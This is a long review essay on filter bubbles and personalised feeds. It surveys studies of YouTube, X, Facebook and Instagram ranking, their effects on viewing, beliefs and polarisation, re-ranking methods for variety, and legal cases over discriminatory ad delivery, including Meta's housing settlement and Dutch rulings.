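Reviews of this literature reach different conclusions. Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, found evidence that filter bubbles exist. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) argues that Pariser's thesis has held up well. Miotto, Wan and Votta (2025), in *Filter bubbles*, think the evidence suggests a more complicated picture.

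Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies published by the end of 2023 to look for reasons for the disagreement. They treated echo chambers and filter bubbles as one subject, and found that the results depended on the method. Computational studies of social media data, including studies of homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, often supported the idea of echo chambers. Studies of what people see, especially surveys covering all their media, tended to challenge it. Terren and Borge's earlier review of 55 studies had found the same split between studies using records of online behaviour and those using people's own reports.

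Both kinds of study could be right about the same person. Suppose Mara reposts only trade unionists on X but watches the television news every evening. A map of who reposts whom would put her in an echo chamber, while a survey of her news sources wouldn't. The survey is the better guide to what she hears about the world, if she remembers her sources accurately. Neither would show whether X had narrowed her feed, because neither follows the feed over time.

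The balance of the literature is also hard to judge. Hartmann and colleagues note that journals may more readily publish studies that find an echo chamber than studies that find none. Hartmann and colleagues also included only work in English, and most of the studies concern the United States.

Albert and colleagues closely analysed 40 of 116 relevant papers and found that researchers had measured three different things under the name "filter bubble". Some look for a loss of variety in what the system recommends, others in what users click on or watch, and others in what users want.

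After four rounds of Mara's loop, cars make up 84% of her recommendations and 88% of her clicks, but her underlying preference hasn't changed. A researcher who measured her feed would report a bubble, one who measured her behaviour would report a slightly worse one, and one who measured her tastes would correctly report that they hadn't narrowed.

### An experiment with slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether narrower recommendations change what people watch or what they think. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans.

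In the first three, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. The researchers took the videos and recommendations from YouTube but controlled the mix. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, two did. Participants with liberal or conservative views on the issue started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a random side. An average session lasted 23 minutes.

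The slanted mix changed what people watched. It raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. Choosing at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points. (It would not have been 25, because the slant followed the last video watched, so one choice from the other side turned the next set of recommendations around.)

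Participants' opinions hardly changed. The researchers scored views on the issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, but most comparisons showed no detectable effect. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where the slanted mix made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative.

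The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either kept the same intensity or became more extreme. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to their views. Moderates' views did shift modestly depending on which side the videos took, so the method could detect persuasion.

This is good evidence that half an hour of one-sided recommendations doesn't radicalise most people on two issues that participants had probably heard argued many times before. It is much weaker evidence about a feed that someone uses every day for years, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

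### Bots that follow the recommendations

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) is an older study of how much of a person's one-sided viewing comes from YouTube's recommendations. The researchers used the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. They picked 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news, and ran the experiments in early 2023.

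For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One then continued with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation beside the current video, one took a random recommendation from beside it, and one took a random recommendation from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. Accounts that chose from the homepage watched the most moderate videos.

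In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user watches. Within about 30 videos, the recommendations beside the video became indistinguishable from a moderate user's. The homepage changed more slowly, still showing a few far-right videos after 90 videos, and it took longer to adjust when the far-right history was longer.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pulling ordinary viewers towards the extremes in early 2023. They are weaker evidence against narrowing, because the researchers measured how partisan the videos were, and a feed of moderate videos can still be monotonous. An account that clicks at random also has no preferences for a feedback loop to amplify. In Mara's feed, such an account would click on cars and cookery at the same rate, and the mix would stop changing.

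The comparison with real people is also weakened because YouTube had probably recommended some of the videos in their histories, so the difference between a person and a rule-following account doesn't measure only what the person wanted. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only desktop records. They studied YouTube after it had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so they can't say whether earlier complaints about the site were right.

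### Do people narrow their own feeds?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, which is a serious objection to the filter bubble thesis. People have always bought newspapers that suited them, and if they choose a narrow range of content wherever they go, a narrow feed is only a record of their choices.

A personalised feed may even broaden what a person sees, since it can include posts from strangers. Hartmann and colleagues summarise a review of nearly 500 articles, in which Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that social media made people's news more varied but also helped like-minded groups to form.

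More sources don't always mean more variety. Ten new channels about engines wouldn't widen the range of topics in Mara's feed. A feed can also be broader than the newspaper she used to read and still become narrower every month, so the finding that platforms broaden people's news doesn't rule out narrowing as Michiels and colleagues defined it.

The appeal to choice is harder to answer, but Liu and colleagues' figures give a partial reply. Participants did prefer their own side. They chose its videos 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random choice would have produced. Changing the mix of recommendations shifted their choices by 6 to 12 points, which is more. In that experiment, what people watched depended on what was on the menu at least as much as on their political tastes. (Some of them may not have been able to tell which side a video was on, since they had only its thumbnail,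 channel name and view count to go by.)

Mara chose every video she clicked on, but she never chose a feed that was 84% cars. Her feed narrowed that far because she liked car videos and the system kept responding to that preference. The narrowing would stop without either one, so asking which is easier to change makes more sense than asking which was really responsible. A platform can change its formula more easily than its users can change their tastes.

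Logé (2025) points out in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* that if a system estimates someone's appetite for variety from past behaviour, a person who has seen only a narrow range will appear to want a narrow range. A platform therefore can't tell from clicks whether it already gives people as much variety as they want, unless it shows them other things now and then.

Some people want a feed about one subject, and a narrow feed protects some users. Narrowing is easier to object to when the user hasn't noticed it, or when the app is her main source of news.

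### Re-ranking for variety

Platforms can add variety when they re-rank the scored items. A classic method, maximal marginal relevance, dates from a 1998 paper by Carbonell and Goldstein. It builds the list one item at a time, each time choosing the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

The platform sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 only relevance counts, and lower values penalise repetition more heavily.

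Suppose a report about a strike is already at the top of Mara's feed. There are two candidates for the next slot. A second strike report has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to the first of 0.9, and a report about school meals has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 0.7, the second strike report scores 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 and the school meals report scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so Mara sees the school meals report next. With λ at 0.9, the scores are 0.675 and 0.53, so she sees the second strike report next.

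This method doesn't guarantee any particular amount of variety. Logé proposes one that does. It measures a list of recommendations by

D = total distance between every pair of items in the list ÷ the largest total that any list of that length could have

The distances come from the vectors the recommender has learned for the items. If a user's D is below a chosen minimum, the system replaces the item closest to the others with the most distant item that the user is still predicted to like well enough. It repeats this until D reaches the minimum, lowering the standard for "well enough" if it runs out of candidates. Logé expects this to make recommendations somewhat less relevant but has not yet tested by how much.

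Another approach, calibration, keeps the mix of recommendations in proportion to the user's tastes, which for Mara would mean keeping cars at 60%. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) tested a form of calibration in a long simulation with 40,000 news articles. This slowed the growth of polarisation but did not stop it.

More varied recommendations may reduce the time people spend on a platform, but the little direct evidence is mixed. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, moderates who had started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. In another, moderates who had started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less with slanted recommendations. These are large effects, since sessions averaged 23 minutes. The researchers suggest that their "moderates" leaned somewhat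 liberal, so a run of conservative videos put them off. If so, the effect of balance depended on whether it replaced videos people liked. The experiments covered only single sessions, so they can't show how balance affects long-term use.

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* objects that users can't see re-ranking happen and have no say in it. Unrequested variety can also go wrong, because an unexpected item may be irrelevant or touch on something traumatic, as Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues (2025) note in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!*. They favour giving people controls, and mention sliders that TikTok introduced in 2024 for seeing more or less of topics such as humour or current affairs. A slider for current affairs lets Mara change how much news she gets, but it doesn't let her ask for a different view of the strike.

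## Does a personalised feed distort a person's picture of the world?

A narrow feed misleads Mara only if she draws conclusions from it. She could watch car videos every evening without supposing that everyone else cares about cars as much as she does. The claim that feeds distort beliefs therefore needs an argument about how people use what they see:

1. People treat their feed as a sample of what is happening and what others think.
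2. The platform selects that sample for the response it is likely to get.
3. People can't see how the selection works.
4. Their estimates of the world therefore go wrong.

Suppose one person in ten in Mara's town is furious about fuel prices. Everybody posts about fuel once a week, and the ranking makes a furious post four times as likely to reach Mara as a calm one. If p is the true share of furious people and w is the advantage their posts get, the share of furious posts in her feed is

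q = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

If 10% of people are furious (p = 0.1) and the feed gives their posts four times the weight of other posts (w = 4), their share of Mara's feed (q) is 0.4 ÷ 1.3, or 31%. If she assumes her feed is a fair sample, she will think there are about three times as many furious people as there are.

If she knew w, she could correct her estimate by dividing the odds she sees by 4, which gives 10%. If she guessed that furious posts had only a twofold advantage, she would get 18%. So she needs to know how much the feed favours anger, not just that it does. A chronological feed might mislead her too, because furious people probably post more often than calm ones.

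### What users know about the selection

The second step is the best supported, since the large platforms rank posts at least partly by predicted reactions. There is much less evidence for the first. Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022), in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*, object that Pariser's filter bubble thesis assumes people go online for politics, when many go for entertainment or company and come across political posts by accident. Such people may draw no conclusions from those posts, or may absorb them without much thought.

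People often know roughly what is going on at the third step. Some of the young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said that highly opinionated users interact more, which leads algorithms to boost their voices. One suspected that money was behind it. But these people had no way of knowing w. A wrong estimate of it would not feel wrong to them either, because, as Figà Talamanca and Arfini argue, knowledge and mere belief feel the same to the person who has them.

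A feed might also seem more varied than it is. Mara could see reports from ten different outlets, all sympathetic to the strikers, and think she had heard every side. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, suggest that this happens on Facebook. They surveyed 451 Romanian users before an election in 2025. People who reported more varied sources also tended to report that their feeds confirmed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.29), as did people who were more aware of algorithmic selection (0.38). The researchers conclude that neither awareness nor apparent variety protects users.

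The survey can't show that the variety was an illusion, because the researchers didn't collect anyone's feed. Only 451 of the 6,625 people who opened the survey finished it, and about two-thirds of them were women. The conclusion also depends heavily on a group of younger users who scored high on all four scales. The abstract calls this the largest of three groups, but the reported group averages are consistent with each other only if it is the smallest, with about 7% of the sample, or 33 people. Someone who tends to tick "completely true" would end up in that group whatever their feed looked like.

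### Do people misjudge one another?

Some errors come from how people interpret posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) cites a study that, according to its title, found that people overestimate moral outrage on social networks and that this leads them to overestimate hostility between groups. If people read posts as angrier than the writers were, a feed that favours angry posts will make the error worse, but a chronological feed won't eliminate it.

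*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different ranking would improve people's estimates. In the experiment, 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

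If ordinary feeds exaggerate how extreme other people are, participants with the alternative feeds should have perceived less support for partisan violence among others. Stray and colleagues found no such effect on average across the five alternatives, and no effect on news knowledge. Participants did become slightly warmer towards the other party, relative to their own, by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the platforms on their phones still saw the ordinary feeds there.

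In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) studied factual errors in people's beliefs using two large panel studies, one on the 2020 American election and one on the COVID-19 pandemic, each paired with records of participants' online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Because this finding is about platform use, it can't isolate the effect of ranking.

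So the last step of the argument has the weakest support, at least for the errors researchers have looked for. None of these studies tested the fuel-price case directly, which would mean asking people how common an opinion or event was and comparing their answers with the truth and with their own feeds.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Feeds can also affect opinions, and the best evidence comes from an experiment on X. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% used the personalised feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and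 the rest kept the feed they had. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

The table shows how people who switched differed, in percentage points, from people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome after about seven weeks | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
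| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Every figure in the middle column is statistically significant except the last, which narrowly misses, and none in the right-hand column is significant. On broader measures that combine several questions, switching the algorithm on moved people to the right by 0.11 standard deviations on policy priorities, 0.08 on the Trump investigations and 0.12 on the war in Ukraine. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly affected which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than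 the other.

The comparison for switching off covers 3,759 people, about three times as many as the 1,206 in the comparison for switching on. An effect of the same size would therefore have been easier to detect, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching off showed no effect.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on the personalised feed and on the chronological one. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common on the personalised feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common there, and liberal posts 3% more common. The average post had 13,212 likes on the personalised feed and 2,781 on the chronological feed.

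This is good evidence that X's ranking changed what people thought, but it doesn't show that their picture of the world became less accurate. Someone who decides that immigration matters more than health care hasn't made a factual mistake. The fall in news posts is more worrying, because it left people with fewer reports to check the activists' claims against.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

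Gauthier and colleagues, whose experiment Graham described, use changes in whom people follow to explain why turning the algorithm on had a different effect from turning it off. People who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts.

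The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't follow anyone through both changes. The people who switched the algorithm off had been using it before the study, and the people who switched it on had been using the chronological feed. Chronological users were older, more likely to be white and to have a college education, and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but the researchers accept that some unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make one group respond differently.

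The change in follows was also small. The switching-on comparison included 556 people whose follows the researchers could see. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account, against 8.0% of those who didn't switch. New follows may help opinions last, but much of the change in opinion probably came from seeing the ranked posts for seven weeks.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

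Earlier experiments, which academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 election, also found no effect from switching off the algorithm on people's political views. In one, led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, some consenting users had a chronological feed for three months. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that this raised political content on Facebook by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and cut uncivil posts by 43%. Users spent less time on both platforms, but their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the parties didn't change significantly.

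Other experiments in the programme reduced particular kinds of content. Showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on their attitudes or belief in false claims. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut what people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and also found no measurable effects, even among those who had seen the most content from such sources.

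Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds lowered people's knowledge of the news. These posts carry most of the political news people see there, and more of that news comes from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. Removing the content most likely to go viral can therefore leave people with a poorer picture of events.

These results seem to contradict the ones from X, but the Meta experiments all took something away from people who already had the personalised feed. On X, too, taking it away had no detectable effect. The Meta experiments can't show how the algorithm affected people when they first started using it. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the programme, suggested other reasons for the lack of effects: three months may be too short, the platforms had existed for many years, and people have other sources of information.

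Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. The personalised feed may therefore have compared better with the chronological one than it would have in ordinary times.

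A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the personalised feed had about 59. If the emergency changes had cut that figure by 24% for the whole experiment, it would otherwise have been 78, and the advantage of the personalised feed would shrink from 41% to 22%. The true correction could well be smaller, because the experiment began in September and the fall came after election day on 3 November. (The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.)

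So the dispute weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation more than it weakens the finding about attitudes. The emergency changes reduced misinformation only in the personalised feed, which should have widened the difference in exposure between the two groups, but their attitudes still didn't diverge.

The 2020 Instagram experiment is also weak evidence about Instagram now. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that it took place before the summer of 2021, when Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in response to TikTok.

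### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, but in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only people's exposure to certain political posts. These posts expressed at least four of eight antidemocratic attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They made up about a tenth of what participants saw on X.

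A total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study in the summer of 2024. After three days with no changes, a browser extension began altering some participants' personalised feeds, pushing the hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and adding more of them in the other. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People shown fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group at the end (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each shift to at least three years of the recent growth in hostility between American parties. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad with fewer hostile posts and more so with more, but these emotional effects had gone by the end of the study.

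The wide intervals leave the size of the effects uncertain, and it is odd that a 91% cut in exposure and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as we would expect if hostile posts make people dislike their opponents, and the effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

When asked after the experiment, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. A platform could probably make a change of this size without most users realising.

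The study by Piccardi and colleagues offers less support for the idea that ranking favours hostility itself. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The researchers think X's ranking probably still amplifies hostile posts, because it favours engaging posts and political posts are engaging.

Piccardi and colleagues measured how people felt about the other party, not what they believed about it, so their experiment doesn't show that a feed distorts a person's picture of the world either. Mara could become colder towards the other party because she now overestimates how many of its supporters favour violence, or because she is tired of reading insults. Stray and colleagues asked about perceived support for violence and found no change.

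### How ranking changes what people post

In all these experiments, every group read posts written by people who were used to ranked feeds. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that the experiments therefore miss a second effect of ranking. People who post learn which messages ranking helps to spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone.

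Suppose one in five of a senator's posts is an attack on the other party. She notices that her attacks reach more people and raises their share to two in five. Users with a chronological feed now see twice as many attacks from her as before, even though no algorithm ranks the posts they see. An experiment that compares them with users of the personalised feed will miss that increase, because both groups see it.

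Partisan attacks do seem to attract more engagement. In *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, Petrova (2026) reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, who got far more engagement for partisan attacks than for posts about their legislative achievements. Munger thinks the largest effect of social media, by far, is the audience's influence on the people who produce content. Stray and colleagues expect that their alternative rankings would reduce hostility more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because authors' incentives would change.

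This is a good reason not to treat a null result from a three-month experiment as conclusive, but it is not yet evidence that ranking has changed the supply of posts. Attacks might draw more likes in a chronological feed too, in which case politicians would be responding to their readers as much as to the algorithm. They may also attack because it brings them donations and television coverage. X has since cut the weight it gives to predicted replies, which allows a rough test. If ranking drives the supply, people who post on X should gradually write fewer posts there designed to start arguments, relative to what they write elsewhere.

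### Does profiling cause the distortion?

In 2023, X's personalised feeds tilted to the right for users on both sides of politics. According to Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their personalised ones. For Republicans and independents, the share was 52.4% in chronological feeds and 54.2% in personalised ones. A defender of personalised feeds could reasonably object that a tilt applied to everyone is a bias of the platform, like a newspaper's editorial line, and not a result of profiling.

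The figures fit this objection well. If X had replaced about 4.5% of the political posts in everyone's feed with the same batch of posts, 93% of them conservative, it would have produced both changes almost exactly. There is no evidence that X did this, but the tilt could arise without the platform knowing anything about its users. Other findings also support the objection. In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, right-leaning posts already had an advantage on an account's first day. Efstratiou and colleagues suggest that right-leaning accounts gained visibility on Twitter because of agitating posts or attention from Musk, neither of which depends on the reader. The fuel-price calculation also uses no information about Mara.

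Profiling had some influence on what people saw. The personalised feed boosted activists from a user's own side more than those from the other side, both for Democrats and for the combined group of Republicans and independents. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, though the sample was too small to be sure. Profiling may not be the cause of that difference, because the same conservative post may be more persuasive to people who already lean conservative.

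The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who cites the rightward shift on X as a harm of profiling. But profiling could still distort beliefs by giving different people different errors. Suppose 10% of local firms have had a strike this year. The ranking makes news about a firm with a strike three times as likely to reach Mara as news about a firm without one, and half as likely to reach Jonas. By the same formula, 25% of the firms in Mara's feed have had a strike, compared with about 5% in Jonas's. If each takes the feed for a fair sample, they will disagree about how common strikes are because the system has learned that one of them likes engine clips and the other likes baking.

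Neither the X experiment nor the Meta one could isolate the effect of profiling, because switching between a personalised and a chronological feed changes the ranking and the profiling together. Researchers could separate them by adding a third feed that ranks posts by overall popularity, using the same scores for every user. Comparing it with the chronological feed would show how ranking affects people's beliefs, and comparing it with the personalised feed would show what profiling adds.

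## When have courts and regulators treated unequal delivery as discrimination?

The best-known legal cases about unequal delivery on social media concern ads for jobs, homes and colleges, not ordinary posts. Discrimination law covered those opportunities long before social media existed. Ads are also easier to test than feeds, because anyone can buy one, choose an audience, and compare that audience with the people the platform showed it to.

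### How an ad for everyone can reach mostly men

An advertiser decides only who may see an ad. Each time a user has a free ad slot, the platform runs an auction among all the ads whose target audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to pick the winner:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

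The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta bids for them.

Suppose a garage advertises for a mechanic and targets men and women equally. The table shows three invented auctions and leaves out ad quality. The garage bids $10 per click in the first two and $15 in the third.

| | Garage's ad, for men | Garage's ad, for women | Best rival, for men | Best rival, for women | Who sees the job |
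|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men are twice as likely to click | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Men |
| Both are equally likely to click, but rivals bid more for women | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Men |
| The same, but the garage bids more | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Everyone |

In the first auction, a twofold difference in predicted clicks shuts women out completely, because only the highest value wins. Real audiences are more mixed because bids and predictions vary from one user to the next. In the second, women are as interested as men, but other advertisers pay more for their attention. In the third, a bigger budget solves the problem.

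Nobody in these examples wants to keep women out of mechanic jobs, and the system may not need to know anyone's sex. Mara, who replays engine clips, would probably see the vacancy, but a qualified mechanic of either sex who watches style videos might not.

### What the experiments found

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, showed that price alone can skew an ad's audience. They ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it at both men and women, but more men saw it. The women who saw it were no less likely to click, so lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Ads cost more to show to young women, so a system that tries to spend a budget efficiently shows the ad to fewer of them.

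In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) also found that price affected who saw an ad, but content had a much larger effect. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. When they ran identical ads on different budgets, the audience was over 55% men on very low budgets and under 45% men on high ones. When they changed the subject and kept the target audience the same, the audience could be over 80% men for bodybuilding ads and over 90% women for cosmetics ads.

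Facebook seems to have predicted some of this before any user had reacted. Ali and colleagues ran ads with stereotypically male and female images made over 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the picture. Facebook delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden image. Users can't have caused that difference, because the ads looked the same to them.

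The researchers also advertised real jobs. In the most extreme cases, ads with the same target audience reached users who were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. These figures come from a small set of ads optimised for clicks, so they don't show how skewed the audience for a typical job ad is.

A platform might reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) tested this defence by pairing jobs that need the same qualifications at employers with different workforces, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the audit found a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. Because the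 paired jobs need the same qualifications, qualifications can't explain Facebook's skew, and the LinkedIn result suggests that such a skew isn't inevitable.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, then tested ads for real colleges and found that Meta's delivery was skewed by race. According to Brody, a lawyer who led the team that developed a lawsuit on this subject, the ads for public colleges went disproportionately to white users and the ads for for-profit colleges to Black users.

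### The American housing settlement

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought Facebook housing ads that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook later agreed to remove age, gender and some location targeting from ads for housing, jobs and credit. That restricted advertisers, but Facebook's own delivery system could still skew the audience.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination in 2019. It argued that Facebook's targeting mechanisms "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" by protected class, as quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Meta reaches settlement regarding housing ads*.

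The Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022, and a judge approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Meta had broken the law.

The system compares a group's share of an ad's views with its share of all recent ad views by people the advertiser was willing to reach. For gender, the difference is

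Variance = ½ × (|men's eligible share − men's actual share| + |women's eligible share − women's actual share|)

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and get 30% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 20%. To close the gap, Meta would have to move a fifth of all views from men to women.

When the variance is too high, the system changes Meta's bids. In the garage's first auction, multiplying the bid for women by 1.6 would raise the ad's value from 0.10 to 0.16, just enough to win. The software that makes these changes receives the latest variance and an embedding (a learned list of numbers) that describes the user, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would help. It doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. Meta needs group data only to measure the variance. It takes gender from what users report and estimates race using proxies (surnames and zip codes), though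 proxies also helped to create the skew.

Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views when measured by gender, and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying pairs of identical ads and labelling one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The ads were really for golf, a hair product, two universities, insurance and financial services. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by gender was already under 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

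The researchers couldn't see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. That assumes the system works, which makes the test somewhat circular. Still, very different ads reached similar audiences once the system was on, as they should if it works.

On average, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost advertisers 12% more. The ad for the hair product normally went disproportionately to Black women. In four of the six tests of that ad, the system reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups being compared. It made the audience more equal partly by showing the ad to fewer people.

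The settlement also measures equality by views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It gives small ads the same weight as large ones. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of the views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the race target while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues show that the terms allow this, but not that Meta did it.

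Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, with weaker results. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair product ad without the system, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they labelled it as a housing ad. They ran this comparison with only one product, but it suggests that Meta corrected the imbalance much less where it had no legal duty to correct it.

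The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023) provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026. Any correction after that date depends on Meta's own policy or a new legal duty.

### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies have decided that Meta's delivery discriminated, which goes further than the American settlement. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found indirect discrimination by gender in job ads on Facebook, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, brought the complaint with the British campaign group Global Witness.

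Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the foundation, described the evidence in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* ("Discrimination in Meta's job ad algorithm confirmed in the Netherlands", 2026). Global Witness paid to advertise real vacancies with neutral pictures and wording. Ads for electricians and mechanics went mainly to men, and those for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women.

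The Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, as Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute placed this duty on Meta even though the advertiser had not asked for unequal delivery and nobody had shown that Meta meant to exclude women.

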